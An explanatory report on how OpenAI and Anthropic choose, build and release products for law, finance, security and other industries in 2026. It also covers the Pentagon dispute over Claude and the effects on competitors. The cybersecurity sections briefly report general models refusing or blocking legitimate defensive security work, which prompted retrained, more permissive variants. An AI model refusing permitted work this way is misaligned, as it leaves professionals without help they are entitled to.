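# How frontier AI developers choose, build and release products for particular industries

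## What turns a general model into a product for one industry

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. These models suit many kinds of work, and the company offers them to the public or to any business. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are frontier developers that also sell domain products, which they build from a general model for a single industry or profession such as law, finance or computer security. Some domain products are little more than the general model with added instructions and data. Others have different weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Whether selling a model to one field changes its risks, and therefore its developer's duties, depends a good deal on what the developer added or changed.

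Two OpenAI products from the late summer of 2026 lie near the ends of this range. Astra for Law, from September, is not a new model but the general model GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index and a set of instructions for legal analysis (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). For GPT-5.6-Cyber, from August, OpenAI further trained its general model GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to improve it at specialised security tasks and partly to make it refuse less, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Security testers can therefore get answers from it that Sol would decline to give.

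### Configurations and trained variants

Astra for Law is a configuration, meaning a domain product that adds instructions, data, tools or settings without changing the model's weights. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a trained variant, because further training changed its weights.

Product names are a poor guide to whether a product uses a separate model. Astra for Law appears in ChatGPT's model menu as "GPT-6 Astra Law", which looks like the name of a separate model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists "GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber" and "GPT-5.5-Cyber" in the company's security range from May 2026. The first is the general model with looser screening for verified users, and the second is a model that OpenAI retrained.

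A product that starts as a configuration of a general model can also lead to changes in the model itself. OpenAI describes ChatGPT for Financial Services as a combination of GPT-6 Astra with financial data, connectors and document templates. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026), OpenAI also says it will train its models further to find, interpret and use this data. It does not specify whether that training will produce a separate finance model or go into the general model. If it goes into the general model, work done for banks will also change the model that everyone else uses.

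### The parts a developer can add or change

The easiest part to add is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. A developer can bundle these into what Anthropic calls skills. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) describes skills as reusable instructions that encode a team's playbooks and standards. A playbook is a firm's own rules about which contract terms it will accept. Each of Anthropic's 12 legal plugins begins with a setup interview, in which the lawyer supplies the playbook, the house style, the firm's tolerance for risk and the chain of people who handle difficult cases. This mostly saves effort, since a lawyer could type the same guidance into the general model. Good instructions may well improve the answers, but they don't change the model's weights or the screening around it.

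Connectors and data add more to what a model can do, at least in the practical sense of which questions it can answer. A connector is software that lets a model read from or act in another company's database or program. With a connector to iManage, a document system for law firms, Claude can work from a client's own files, which training on public text could not supply. A connector need not widen the user's permissions. Anthropic notes that results from Ironclad, a contract system, include only what each user may already see. Some connectors can also make changes. The one for Datasite, whose online data rooms hold confidential papers during mergers, lets Claude create folders and invite users, so an error could expose documents, which a wrong answer in a chat window would not do.

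A developer can host outside data itself instead of connecting to it. OpenAI indexes and stores material from providers such as PitchBook and Crunchbase for its finance customers. The customers need no separate contract and can trace a figure back to the passage it came from.

Workflow software arranges these pieces in the order a profession uses them. In May 2026 Anthropic released ten finance templates for jobs such as drafting pitchbooks and closing the monthly accounts. According to the company's description in Markets Media's *Anthropic Introduces Agents for Financial Services* (2026), each template contains skills, connectors and subagents, which are additional Claude models that the main one calls on for sub-tasks such as checking a method. A bank can run the same template as a plugin at an analyst's desk or let it run autonomously on Anthropic's platform, for example on a nightly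 schedule, with a log of every tool call. The templates save a lot of effort without changing the model's weights, but they change how much the model does between human checks. Anthropic says users review and approve the work before it is filed or goes to a client, but reviewing a whole night's output is a different job from watching an analyst's financial model being built in a spreadsheet.

Further training can change what a model can do, which requests it refuses, or both. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, an April 2026 version of GPT-5.4 that refuses legitimate security work less often and can also analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI followed it three weeks later with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it trained primarily to be more permissive and did not expect to beat plain GPT-5.5 on every security test.

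Two separate mechanisms can stop a product from answering a request. A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency, stored in its weights, to decline certain requests. System-level safeguards are checks outside the model, such as classifiers (programs that sort requests and answers by risk), that can stop an exchange regardless of what the model would have done. The two can look much alike to the user. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks GPT-5.5 for a working demonstration of an already published software flaw, and either the system flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or the model declines and offers safer help.

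A developer can lift system-level safeguards for some customers without changing the model's weights, but removing a trained refusal generally takes more training. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the system-level safeguards on and 2.0% under an access level that removes them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Nearly all the refusals on this test therefore came from the model's training. However, the test covers only the more dangerous kinds of security work, and OpenAI acknowledges that its system-level safeguards were also blocking legitimate defensive tasks.

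Contract terms set what the developer may see, keep or do with the model's answers, without changing the answers themselves. Under zero data retention, for instance, the developer does not store a customer's requests and answers. Riley reports that eligible law firms can have this when they use OpenAI's programming interface, and that human reviewers do not by default see what firms do in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, it warned that access to permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, especially where customers came through another company's platform and OpenAI could see less about who was using the model and why. Zero data retention protects a law firm's clients, but in a security product it would remove the record that an investigator wants after an attack.

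An access tier is a level of permission that gives vetted customers capabilities withheld from others. On its own, it controls who may use a product without changing the product. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* therefore separates GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model, from Daybreak, the programme through which approved customers reach it. Not every restriction on customers is a response to danger. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Financial Services only to "eligible financial institutions" and gives no criteria in the announcement. Data licences or a cautious commercial launch would explain that restriction at least as well as fear of misuse.

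The last part is people who work closely with customers. OpenAI has placed engineers inside law firms to build tools on ChatGPT Enterprise. At Sullivan & Cromwell, Riley writes, the result was an agreement analyser that uses the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedents to review new deals and propose edits. The firm saves effort and gets a tool that competitors can't buy off the shelf, although they can use the same model. Developers can also learn from this kind of work. OpenAI expects its work with Morgan Stanley and Evercore, the two banks that helped design the finance product, to inform later training.

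### Safety frameworks and system cards

Developers also apply their own rules before any of these parts reaches a customer. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules that sets the safeguards required for capabilities posing severe risks. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for hacking ability that include "High" and, above it, "Critical". OpenAI judged that both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber reached High but not Critical.

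In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its next general model, Astra, after safety testing showed that it had crossed the threshold for critical hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). The company released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Within two weeks, OpenAI had built both its finance and legal products on the model, so a law firm that only needs case law is using a model whose release was delayed because of its hacking abilities.

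A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and their results. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which covers a family of three general models, including Sol, on the day their limited preview began. When it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, however, OpenAI announced its threshold decision and promised to publish the system card later. Customers could therefore apply for the trained variant knowing that decision but without seeing most of the evidence for it.

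### From general access to industry products, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic began selling Claude for Financial Services in July 2025. Around October, OpenAI began a private beta of Codex Security, a tool that monitors code for flaws and proposes fixes. OpenAI's help for banks was then mostly guidance. Its *ChatGPT for financial services* (2025), first published in December, is a kit of guides, tools and examples for institutions adopting AI. The company did not have a finance product of its own until nine months later.

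In early 2026 the developers released products closer to professionals' daily work. Anthropic had released its first legal plugin by 3 February, and the shares of several legal publishers fell sharply (Wilbur, *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders*, 2026). That month OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetting programme for security professionals, and it released GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April. Anthropic released its ten finance templates on 5 May (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks*, 2026), and OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. On 12 May Anthropic added more than 20 legal connectors and the 12 legal plugins. Its *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* (2026), published on 15 May, set out a three-phase plan for adopting them.

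Around the beginning of June, OpenAI created a dedicated legal business and hired a co-founder of Ironclad, the contract-software company. Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* interprets the move as a sign that OpenAI sees law as a strategic market in its own right. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, ChatGPT for Financial Services on 10 September and Astra for Law on 17 September. The finance and legal products came one and two weeks, respectively, after the general model they are built on, so OpenAI had presumably been preparing both while still testing that model.

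Anthropic has added products for particular industries without replacing its general ones. Its version of Claude for government was generally available by 1 October, according to Hale's *Anthropic wants to get Claude working across all Government arms* (2026). In November, the website menu on Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026) listed two products under "Specialized", Claude Security and Claude Science. That month the company also launched a set of office tools for white-collar workers of any kind, including a Claude that joins video calls, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools* (2026).

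### The decisions, in order

A developer that wants to sell to one industry has to choose the industry, decide what to build for it, and find out whether the product works. It also has to judge whether the product makes misuse more likely, decide who should have access, and work out which laws and which of its own safety rules apply. After release, it has to decide what to change. This order is a reconstruction from announcements and products, and real projects surely don't follow it exactly. For example, OpenAI's work with Morgan Stanley and Evercore shaped both where in finance OpenAI started and what it built there.

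No developer has published its full internal procedure for choosing, building and releasing products for particular industries. AI companies also disclose little in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and OpenAI and Anthropic were in a middle group that averaged 36. Some of the drop may be due to revised indicators and the addition of new companies. The indicators cover each company's flagship model and general practices, so a developer could score well without disclosing anything about why it picked law before medicine.

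## How developers choose which industries to enter

OpenAI and Anthropic give their reasons for choosing industries in interviews, launch announcements and job advertisements, usually after they have chosen and have a product to sell. Seven considerations recur: the size of the market, how closely the work resembles coding, whether anyone can check the model's output, whether people in the industry already use the model, whether the companies that own the industry's data will cooperate, how heavily the industry is regulated, and whether the model is good enough yet. Neither company has published a ranking of industries or explained how it weighs these considerations against one another.

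### Why Anthropic started with finance

When Anthropic released its finance product in 2025, Jonathan Pelosi, its head of industry for financial services, told the technology news site VentureBeat that the company had chosen finance partly because Claude's models "were already particularly well-suited for financial workloads". Anthropic had always put businesses ahead of consumers, which he said had made the models good at complicated quantitative analysis and large-scale data extraction. Many banks and insurers employ engineers who could build their own AI tools, but Pelosi expected these firms to prefer a ready-made product because building tools isn't their main business. He also called finance a natural next step for a company focused on safety and responsibility, though the same reasoning would apply equally to medicine.

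His point about the models fits an argument made by Nick Lin, the finance team's product manager and a former investment banker. Lin argued that companies run on code, so a model that writes code well also handles their complex systems well, according to TeamDay's *Claude for Finance*, a summary of the team's own account. A banker's spreadsheet is a set of formulas that depend on one another, much like a small program. According to Palazzolo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Code Helped Brex Write 80% of a New Codebase*, coding and financial services are among the uses of AI that people most often call promising.

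Anthropic also had customers in finance before it had a finance product. Aaron Linsky of the hedge fund Bridgewater says in Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* that his group had been developing tools with Claude since 2023. Claude powered the first versions of an assistant that wrote Python code, drew charts and worked through financial analyses for the fund's investment analysts. Anthropic therefore had about two years to learn from such customers what analysts wanted.

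Financial firms want output they can check. The founders of Kepler, which built a financial research tool on Claude, spoke with 147 firms before starting the company. People at nearly all of them said they wanted AI for research but did not trust the results, according to Anthropic's *How Kepler built verifiable AI for financial services with Claude*. Kepler sells verification, so it had reason to notice this complaint, but it is easy to believe. Anthropic's own finance product links every data point to its source, according to its *Transform financial services with Claude*. An analyst can then confirm a revenue figure in seconds, though the link helps much less in judging whether the company is worth buying.

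The sources behind those links belong to other companies, so a finance product needs their cooperation. At launch, Anthropic had ready-made connectors to FactSet, PitchBook, S&P Capital IQ and Morningstar, among others. These partners can also be customers. One supplier of market data, quoted in Anthropic's *Claude for financial services*, offers its data and research through Claude, and its engineers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

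### Existing users and regulation

Customer use seems to have counted for even more in law. By May 2026 lawyers were the heaviest users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, with over three times the usage of any other job function. In Artificial Lawyer's *AL Interview* (2026), Mark Pike, who leads the legal product, gave this as a reason for a dedicated legal range. More than 20,000 people had registered for a legal webinar in April, and usage at the law firm Freshfields had grown by about 500% in six weeks, though he did not give the starting level. But Anthropic had offered a legal plugin since February, so these numbers are better evidence of why it expanded in law than of why it first entered the field.

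Pike also argued that Claude suits legal work because lawyers have to follow a defined term through a contract's exhibits and schedules and understand how the whole document fits together. Pike is an associate general counsel at Anthropic who built tools for the company's own legal team, one of the first users of its technology in law. LawNext's *Inside Claude for Legal* (2026) traces the product back to that work.

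Anthropic's executives describe early and fast-growing demand from heavily regulated industries. In STVP's *AI for Traditional Industries* (2024), a clip from a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said large traditional businesses were some of the company's earliest adopters. She mentioned insurance, healthcare and legal services, and credited Claude's reliability. A later Forward Future profile of the Anthropic executive Paul Smith lists banking, insurance, healthcare and life sciences among its fastest-growing segments. Both executives were promoting Claude, but there are plausible commercial reasons for this demand. Regulated firms have a lot of paperwork and the money to pay for help with it, and a developer that meets their requirements once can sell to many firms under the same rules. Meeting those requirements takes work, however, and VentureBeat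 reported worries in regulated industries that the technical standard behind Claude's connectors still lacked some of the identity checks they need.

A developer's interest in an industry can also predate any market analysis. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, Amodei said the founders had talked about uses in biology and healthcare "from day one". She reported considerable adoption in those fields around the release of Opus 4.5, which she considered a big step up. Perhaps the model had become good enough for Anthropic to act on its early interest.

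### Who owns the decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's job advertisement *Product Lead, Healthcare* makes one person the "DRI", or directly responsible individual, accountable for the healthcare plan, priorities and results. The lead looks for the most painful problems among insurers, hospitals and health technology companies, defines what to build and brings it to market. The lead also meets regulators and journalists who want to discuss healthcare with Anthropic. The job carries authority over what to build within healthcare, but Anthropic had already picked the industry when it advertised the job, and the advertisement doesn't show who made that choice.

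An advertisement for a sales job in London bears more directly on that earlier choice. The person hired for Anthropic's *GTM Strategy & Operations (Industries), EMEA* role ("GTM" means go-to-market, the planning of sales) works with sales and regional leaders on which countries and sectors to prioritize, and continually looks for openings in the market. They also prepare reviews of each industry's performance for executives and updates for the board. Sales staff thus help rank industries, at least when deciding where to sell. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its executives or board must approve each new domain product.

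Customers influence the product through its engineers. Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Vertical AI Products (Multiple Roles)*, a job advertisement online by May 2026, seeks managers for its Verticals team (a vertical is a single industry). The managers join sales conversations and turn what they hear into engineering priorities. In one example project, a manager maps a customer's core workflow, such as the queue of treatments awaiting an insurer's approval, and turns the map into a development plan. The managers also help design tests for the industry's work and report the model's failures to researchers, so requests from a bank or insurer can reach the people who train the general model.

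The healthcare advertisement lists safety, policy, legal and compliance, along with research and sales, among the functions that the product lead has to coordinate. The engineering managers work with security and legal staff on the compliance that customers require. Neither advertisement mentions safety or legal staff having the power to stop a product, but job advertisements rarely cover such things, so this is weak evidence that they lack it. The healthcare product lead does, however, gather safety and legal concerns while also being accountable for building the healthcare business.

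### Four industry teams at different stages

The Verticals team covered finance, life sciences, healthcare and law. Anthropic wrote that most of the four teams were still forming and shipping their first products. Those further along had products "already live with enterprise customers", presumably including finance, whose product had been on sale since July 2025. The finance team was working on closer integration with the software that bankers, asset managers, insurers and corporate finance staff already use. Anthropic's list of vacancies, *Join our team*, has a separate opening for an engineering manager in finance.

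The life sciences product was already in use by early customers and growing. It is a research platform on which Claude directs specialist agents for computational biology, literature review and regulatory review. Anthropic was also investing in its underlying models' ability in biology and chemistry. In healthcare, the company was "earlier" and still setting up its team, which would start with insurers' paperwork and lay the groundwork for clinical uses over time. For law, the advertisement invites applications but does not describe the team, even though Anthropic launched its legal range on 12 May.

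A launch date can mislead readers about how mature an industry team is. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare and Life Sciences on 11 January 2026, according to Briefly's *Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei says trusted enterprise AI will transcend the hype*. Four months later, Anthropic was still recruiting people to define the healthcare product.

Developers continue to make choices after entering an industry. In September 2026 Anthropic extended its finance line to financial advisers and wealth managers, with features for their compliance work (The News International, *Anthropic's new Claude tool targets financial advisors*, 2026). By November the menu on Anthropic's customer story *Tribe AI Q and A* listed finance under "Industries" but law and cybersecurity under "Departments". The difference affects market size. Almost any large company has lawyers and security staff, so a legal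 product can sell to many companies besides law firms.

### Finance, healthcare administration and security compared

The table applies the seven considerations to three fields that developers have entered. "Sourced" marks points that a developer or a named publication has stated, and "inferred" marks judgements based on the nature of the work or the products on sale. Almost everything in the security column is inferred, because developers' announcements discuss helping defenders at length but give little explanation of why security was a better business than other fields.

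| Consideration | Finance | Healthcare administration | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the market | Inferred: large, since it spans banking, insurance, asset management and corporate finance | Sourced: Anthropic puts waste on US administration at hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Inferred: large, since nearly every organisation has software to protect |
| Likeness to coding | Sourced: TeamDay reports Lin's argument that coding skill carries over | Inferred: moderate, since claims follow written rules but records are messy | Inferred: very close, since finding flaws largely means reading code |
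| Output that people can check | Sourced: Anthropic links each data point to its source | Inferred: partly, since a reviewer can compare a decision with the insurer's policy | Inferred: high, since a tester can often run the program to see whether a flaw is real |
| Existing customer use | Sourced: Anthropic quotes Bridgewater on its use since 2023 | Sourced: Amodei named healthcare and insurance as early adopters, in the STVP clip | Inferred: likely, since programmers already used the models on their own code |
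| Data partners | Sourced: VentureBeat names FactSet, PitchBook and others | Sourced: Anthropic makes data partnerships part of the new lead's job | Inferred: less necessary, since the main material is the customer's own code |
| Regulatory burden | Sourced: VentureBeat reports concern about identity checks | Sourced: Anthropic requires readiness for HIPAA, the US law on health privacy | Inferred: lighter professional rules, but a serious risk of misuse |
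| Model good enough | Sourced: yes, according to Pelosi in VentureBeat | Sourced: not for every use, since the lead must spot where it falls short, according to Anthropic | Inferred: yes, since OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability as High or above |

Finance does well on nearly every row, which makes Pelosi's account believable even though he was selling the product. Healthcare administration has the clearest published argument about money, but its answers about data and the model are the least settled. This fits Anthropic's decision to begin with insurers' claims and approvals and leave clinical work for later. A mistaken claim can cost a patient money or delay treatment, but staff have a written policy to check it against and can usually reopen it.

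Security looks like the most natural field for a company whose models write code. It is also strongly dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes), because an attacker could exploit the same flaws that a defender finds and repairs. None of the seven considerations covers this danger. The danger seems to have changed how developers sell to security customers more than whether they sell to them. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model as its more widely available Fable 5.1, but has different safeguards and is limited to trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences.

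### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on military use

A developer can also enter a market but prohibit some uses of its product. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of these terms and the dispute that followed on a court opinion.

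In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

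Amodei said he was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the model for anything the law allows, which would leave Anthropic no say in lawful military decisions. It also worried about depending on Anthropic. A majority of the federal appeals court in Washington held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department considered authorised and necessary.

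Anthropic's bans were only contract terms, but the fear the judges accepted was about the model itself, which Anthropic trains and could change. Any customer that builds its work around a model faces some version of this problem, though few use models for weapons.

The courts have so far disagreed. The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. According to Huamani, the judge concluded that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

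On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Five weeks later, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

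*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that keeping the two bans has been expensive enough for Anthropic to warn investors about the Pentagon in the filing for its share sale. The company still wants government business. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Partnerships* announced $150 million over three years for a federal science programme. On 27 October, it announced an agreement that gives government partners a 40% discount on Claude, made with the agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing.

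### From general models to industry teams

In 2025 neither company suggested that it meant to build for one industry after another. Pelosi told VentureBeat that Anthropic's intention "is not to build a Claude for every vertical", although he said it might extend special features to other industries at some point. The Verticals team covers only four industries, so it doesn't flatly contradict him. But Anthropic now had a standing group for making industry products, which is more than his remark suggested.

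OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, went further that year at a Seattle conference, where he suggested that startup founders look to specialised applications and industries that OpenAI was unlikely to pursue in depth, such as manufacturing processes. According to GeekWire, his test for what OpenAI would pursue was whether it lay on "the critical path to general intelligence". Contract review seems unlikely to meet that test.

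In 2026 OpenAI entered finance and law. On 2 June it released finance plugins for Codex, its coding agent, which Linas (2026) said turned it into a stock analyst or investment banker on demand. Around the same time it set up its legal business under Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of Ironclad. Ironclad had built its contract-review tools on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had been an Ironclad customer. Legal IT Insider notes that OpenAI executives had begun to say that "the model alone is no longer the product", and considers law attractive because it combines high-value work with large volumes of documents.

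OpenAI has not explained how this fits with Kwon's test. The most likely explanation is that entering an industry came to require fewer resources. Astra for Law needed no new model, so it may have taken little away from research on general intelligence. Competition probably mattered too, since OpenAI formed its legal business only weeks after Anthropic launched its legal products. Anthropic also had another reason to enter more industries. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from a company that also supplies data through Claude, calls Anthropic's reliance on its coding business a concentration risk. Neither developer has confirmed these motives.

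Kwon's advice now looks less sound for startups that chose law. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes a product that legal technology companies such as Harvey and Legora can build on, but that OpenAI also sells directly to the law firms those companies serve.

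## Competition, revenue and conflict with existing customers

Harvey built its legal assistant on OpenAI's models, and its closest rival, Legora, built on Anthropic's Claude, as Goodman explains in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore earning money from legal work before either had a legal product. Selling directly to lawyers could earn them more, but it meant competing with companies that buy their models.

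### Why developers sell more than model access

If a developer sells only access to its models, it charges by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and competitors can undercut that price. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

A domain product gives customers something to pay for besides cheap tokens, and in principle developers can charge more for it. Anthropic's first legal plugin is poor evidence of that, because the company published it as open source. Anthropic charges large organisations on its self-service plan from $20 per user per month plus usage, and usage made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The plugin probably earns money mainly by getting lawyers to give Claude more work, since an agent checking 300 contracts uses far more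 tokens than answering a lawyer's question about one clause.

A product that fits closely into a customer's work is also harder to replace. PitchBook makes this argument about Claude Code, which companies have built into the systems they use to test and release software. It puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months and argues that switching costs last longer. Law firms and other highly regulated customers can't switch models quickly either, according to Legal Geek's *AI game plans*.

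How easily customers can leave a domain product depends on what it contains. Damien Behan, innovation director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman that the legal plugin was effectively a set of prompts that would work with any language model. A firm could take those prompts to a competing developer in an afternoon, but moving a set of approved connectors and changing the habits of several hundred lawyers would take much longer.

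Many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. By August 2026 OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in business spending, according to an analysis of more than 70,000 US companies described in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026). Pricing may have contributed. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic was strict about discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, which gave OpenAI a chance to be more flexible.

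Working closely with an industry also shows a developer where its models fail, which can guide later training. Confidentiality limits this learning. If a law firm has zero data retention, for example, the developer has no stored conversations to study. Developers probably benefit more from learning what a partner at the firm asks for and what makes an answer good enough to send to a client.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and retrain, make these issues more urgent. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of the largest, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Sacra reports that American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer it on US-only servers with zero data retention. This addresses two objections that a bank or law firm might have to a Chinese model. PitchBook argues that open-weight models lack the integration and support that keep large customers, but a company like Harvey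 can add those itself.

### The February 2026 share falls

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic announced 11 open-source plugins for Claude Cowork, which lets users give Claude access to a folder on their computer and assign it tasks there. The legal plugin added instructions for reviewing contracts, tracking compliance and sorting non-disclosure agreements. *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI (2026 Guide)* (Pajkovic, 2026) dates the plugin's launch to the following Monday, 2 February.

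Shares in legal publishers and software companies then fell. According to Goodman, Thomson Reuters lost about 15% of its value, RELX (the owner of LexisNexis) 14%, Wolters Kluwer 13% and LegalZoom nearly 20%. Software companies including DocuSign, Salesforce and Adobe lost between 7% and 11%.

Goodman doesn't give the period for these figures, but they are probably one-day falls. Pajkovic reports that RELX had its steepest one-day decline since 1988. Thomson Reuters shares fell more than 30% over the initial selloff, about twice Goodman's figure, according to *Legal AI is splitting in two—and most people miss the difference* (Wong, 2026). Wong is the company's chief product officer, so he had no reason to exaggerate the damage.

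Goodman gives a third figure, writing that Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and "related legal technology stocks" lost more than $285 billion over five trading days. That seems too much for legal companies alone. If their shares fell 15% to 30%, the companies would have been worth about $1 trillion to $2 trillion beforehand, so the total presumably includes a lot of general software companies. Losses across the sector approached $1 trillion when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a new general model, on 6 February.

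Michael Kennedy, who heads innovation at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that anyone could already have built a version of the plugin with Claude Code and their own playbooks. He thought the market paid attention because Anthropic had put its name on a polished product that anybody could use. Robert Ambrogi, who writes the legal technology blog LawSites, pointed to a change in Anthropic's role. Many legal software companies had assumed their model supplier would stay neutral, but Anthropic was now selling the model, the software around it and the workflow together.

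The plugin may not explain the whole fall. The analyst Raymond Blyd noted that the three big publishers' shares had peaked before July 2025. Investors were also still keen on private legal AI companies. Soon after the selloff, Harvey was in talks to raise money at an $11 billion valuation and Legora at $5 billion to $6 billion, although Anthropic's plugin competed more directly with them than with a publisher of case law. Kennedy thought investors were betting against the publishers' growth more than their survival, which fits this pattern better than a general panic about legal software would.

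### Thomson Reuters' reply

Wong responded to the selloff by describing a company's chief lawyer who had tried Claude for contract review, only for Claude to draw on Wikipedia. He called the model remarkably capable and blamed the system around it. Claude relied on what was available because that system had no legal database, no precedents from the firm and no expert checking the result.

Wong divides legal work into two kinds. The first, such as comparing a contract with a company's own playbook or managing bills and timesheets, needs no outside legal authority. The second, such as researching an unsettled question of law, does need it, because somebody will have to cite and defend the answer. He wrote that Anthropic's plugin handled the first kind "extremely well" and put Harvey and Legora mostly in the same category. For the second kind he recommended CoCounsel, his company's AI product,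 which draws on its Westlaw database of court decisions and statutes. Thousands of legal experts help keep the company's material organised and up to date.

Wong was selling the product his argument favours, but Kennedy, a potential customer, agreed that the publishers' content gives them real protection. OpenAI seems to have accepted the point about sources too, since it gave Astra for Law a legal search index. But the index also suggests a weakness in Wong's position, because court decisions and statutes are largely public and a developer can assemble its own collection. Decades of expert notes on those decisions would be much harder to reproduce, though.

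The argument also relies heavily on expert oversight of the sources, which doesn't guarantee that the model will interpret them correctly. A model can cite a real case from Westlaw and still misstate what the court decided.

### Rivals that supply each other

Within a month of the selloff, the publishers and Anthropic were working together. At an event on 24 February, Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to DocuSign, LegalZoom and other business software. Thomson Reuters' chief executive spoke on a customer panel there, and a video showed how his company had used Anthropic's tools to rebuild its CoCounsel agent. LexisNexis announced the same day that it was adding Anthropic's legal plugin to its own AI platform, Protégé.

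Thomson Reuters' shares rose 11% and RELX's 5.5%. Goodman credits the news of cooperation, while Wong credits his company's announcement that CoCounsel had reached one million users. The two came out within hours of each other, so we can't tell from the share price which mattered more.

Thomson Reuters supplied a connector that lets Claude use CoCounsel and bring Westlaw material into a task, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. LexisNexis instead runs Anthropic's plugins inside its own platform and doesn't give Claude access to its collection, which Activant considers the more guarded approach. This keeps lawyers who use LexisNexis in its product. Thomson Reuters can reach lawyers who prefer to work in Claude, but it may become just one of many sources they use there.

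OpenAI's legal launch in September produced similar arrangements. *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the company announced 26 new ChatGPT plugins from legal technology companies but named only Harvey, iManage, Legora and Thomson Reuters. Harvey and Legora are now OpenAI's customers, suppliers and competitors.

LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) put the legal AI companies' combined valuations at $20 billion and concluded in its full headline that "The AI Labs Get the Rent". A legal startup that resents paying one lab for its models can switch to another. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. But OpenAI now also sells a legal product, so Spellbook still buys from a competitor.

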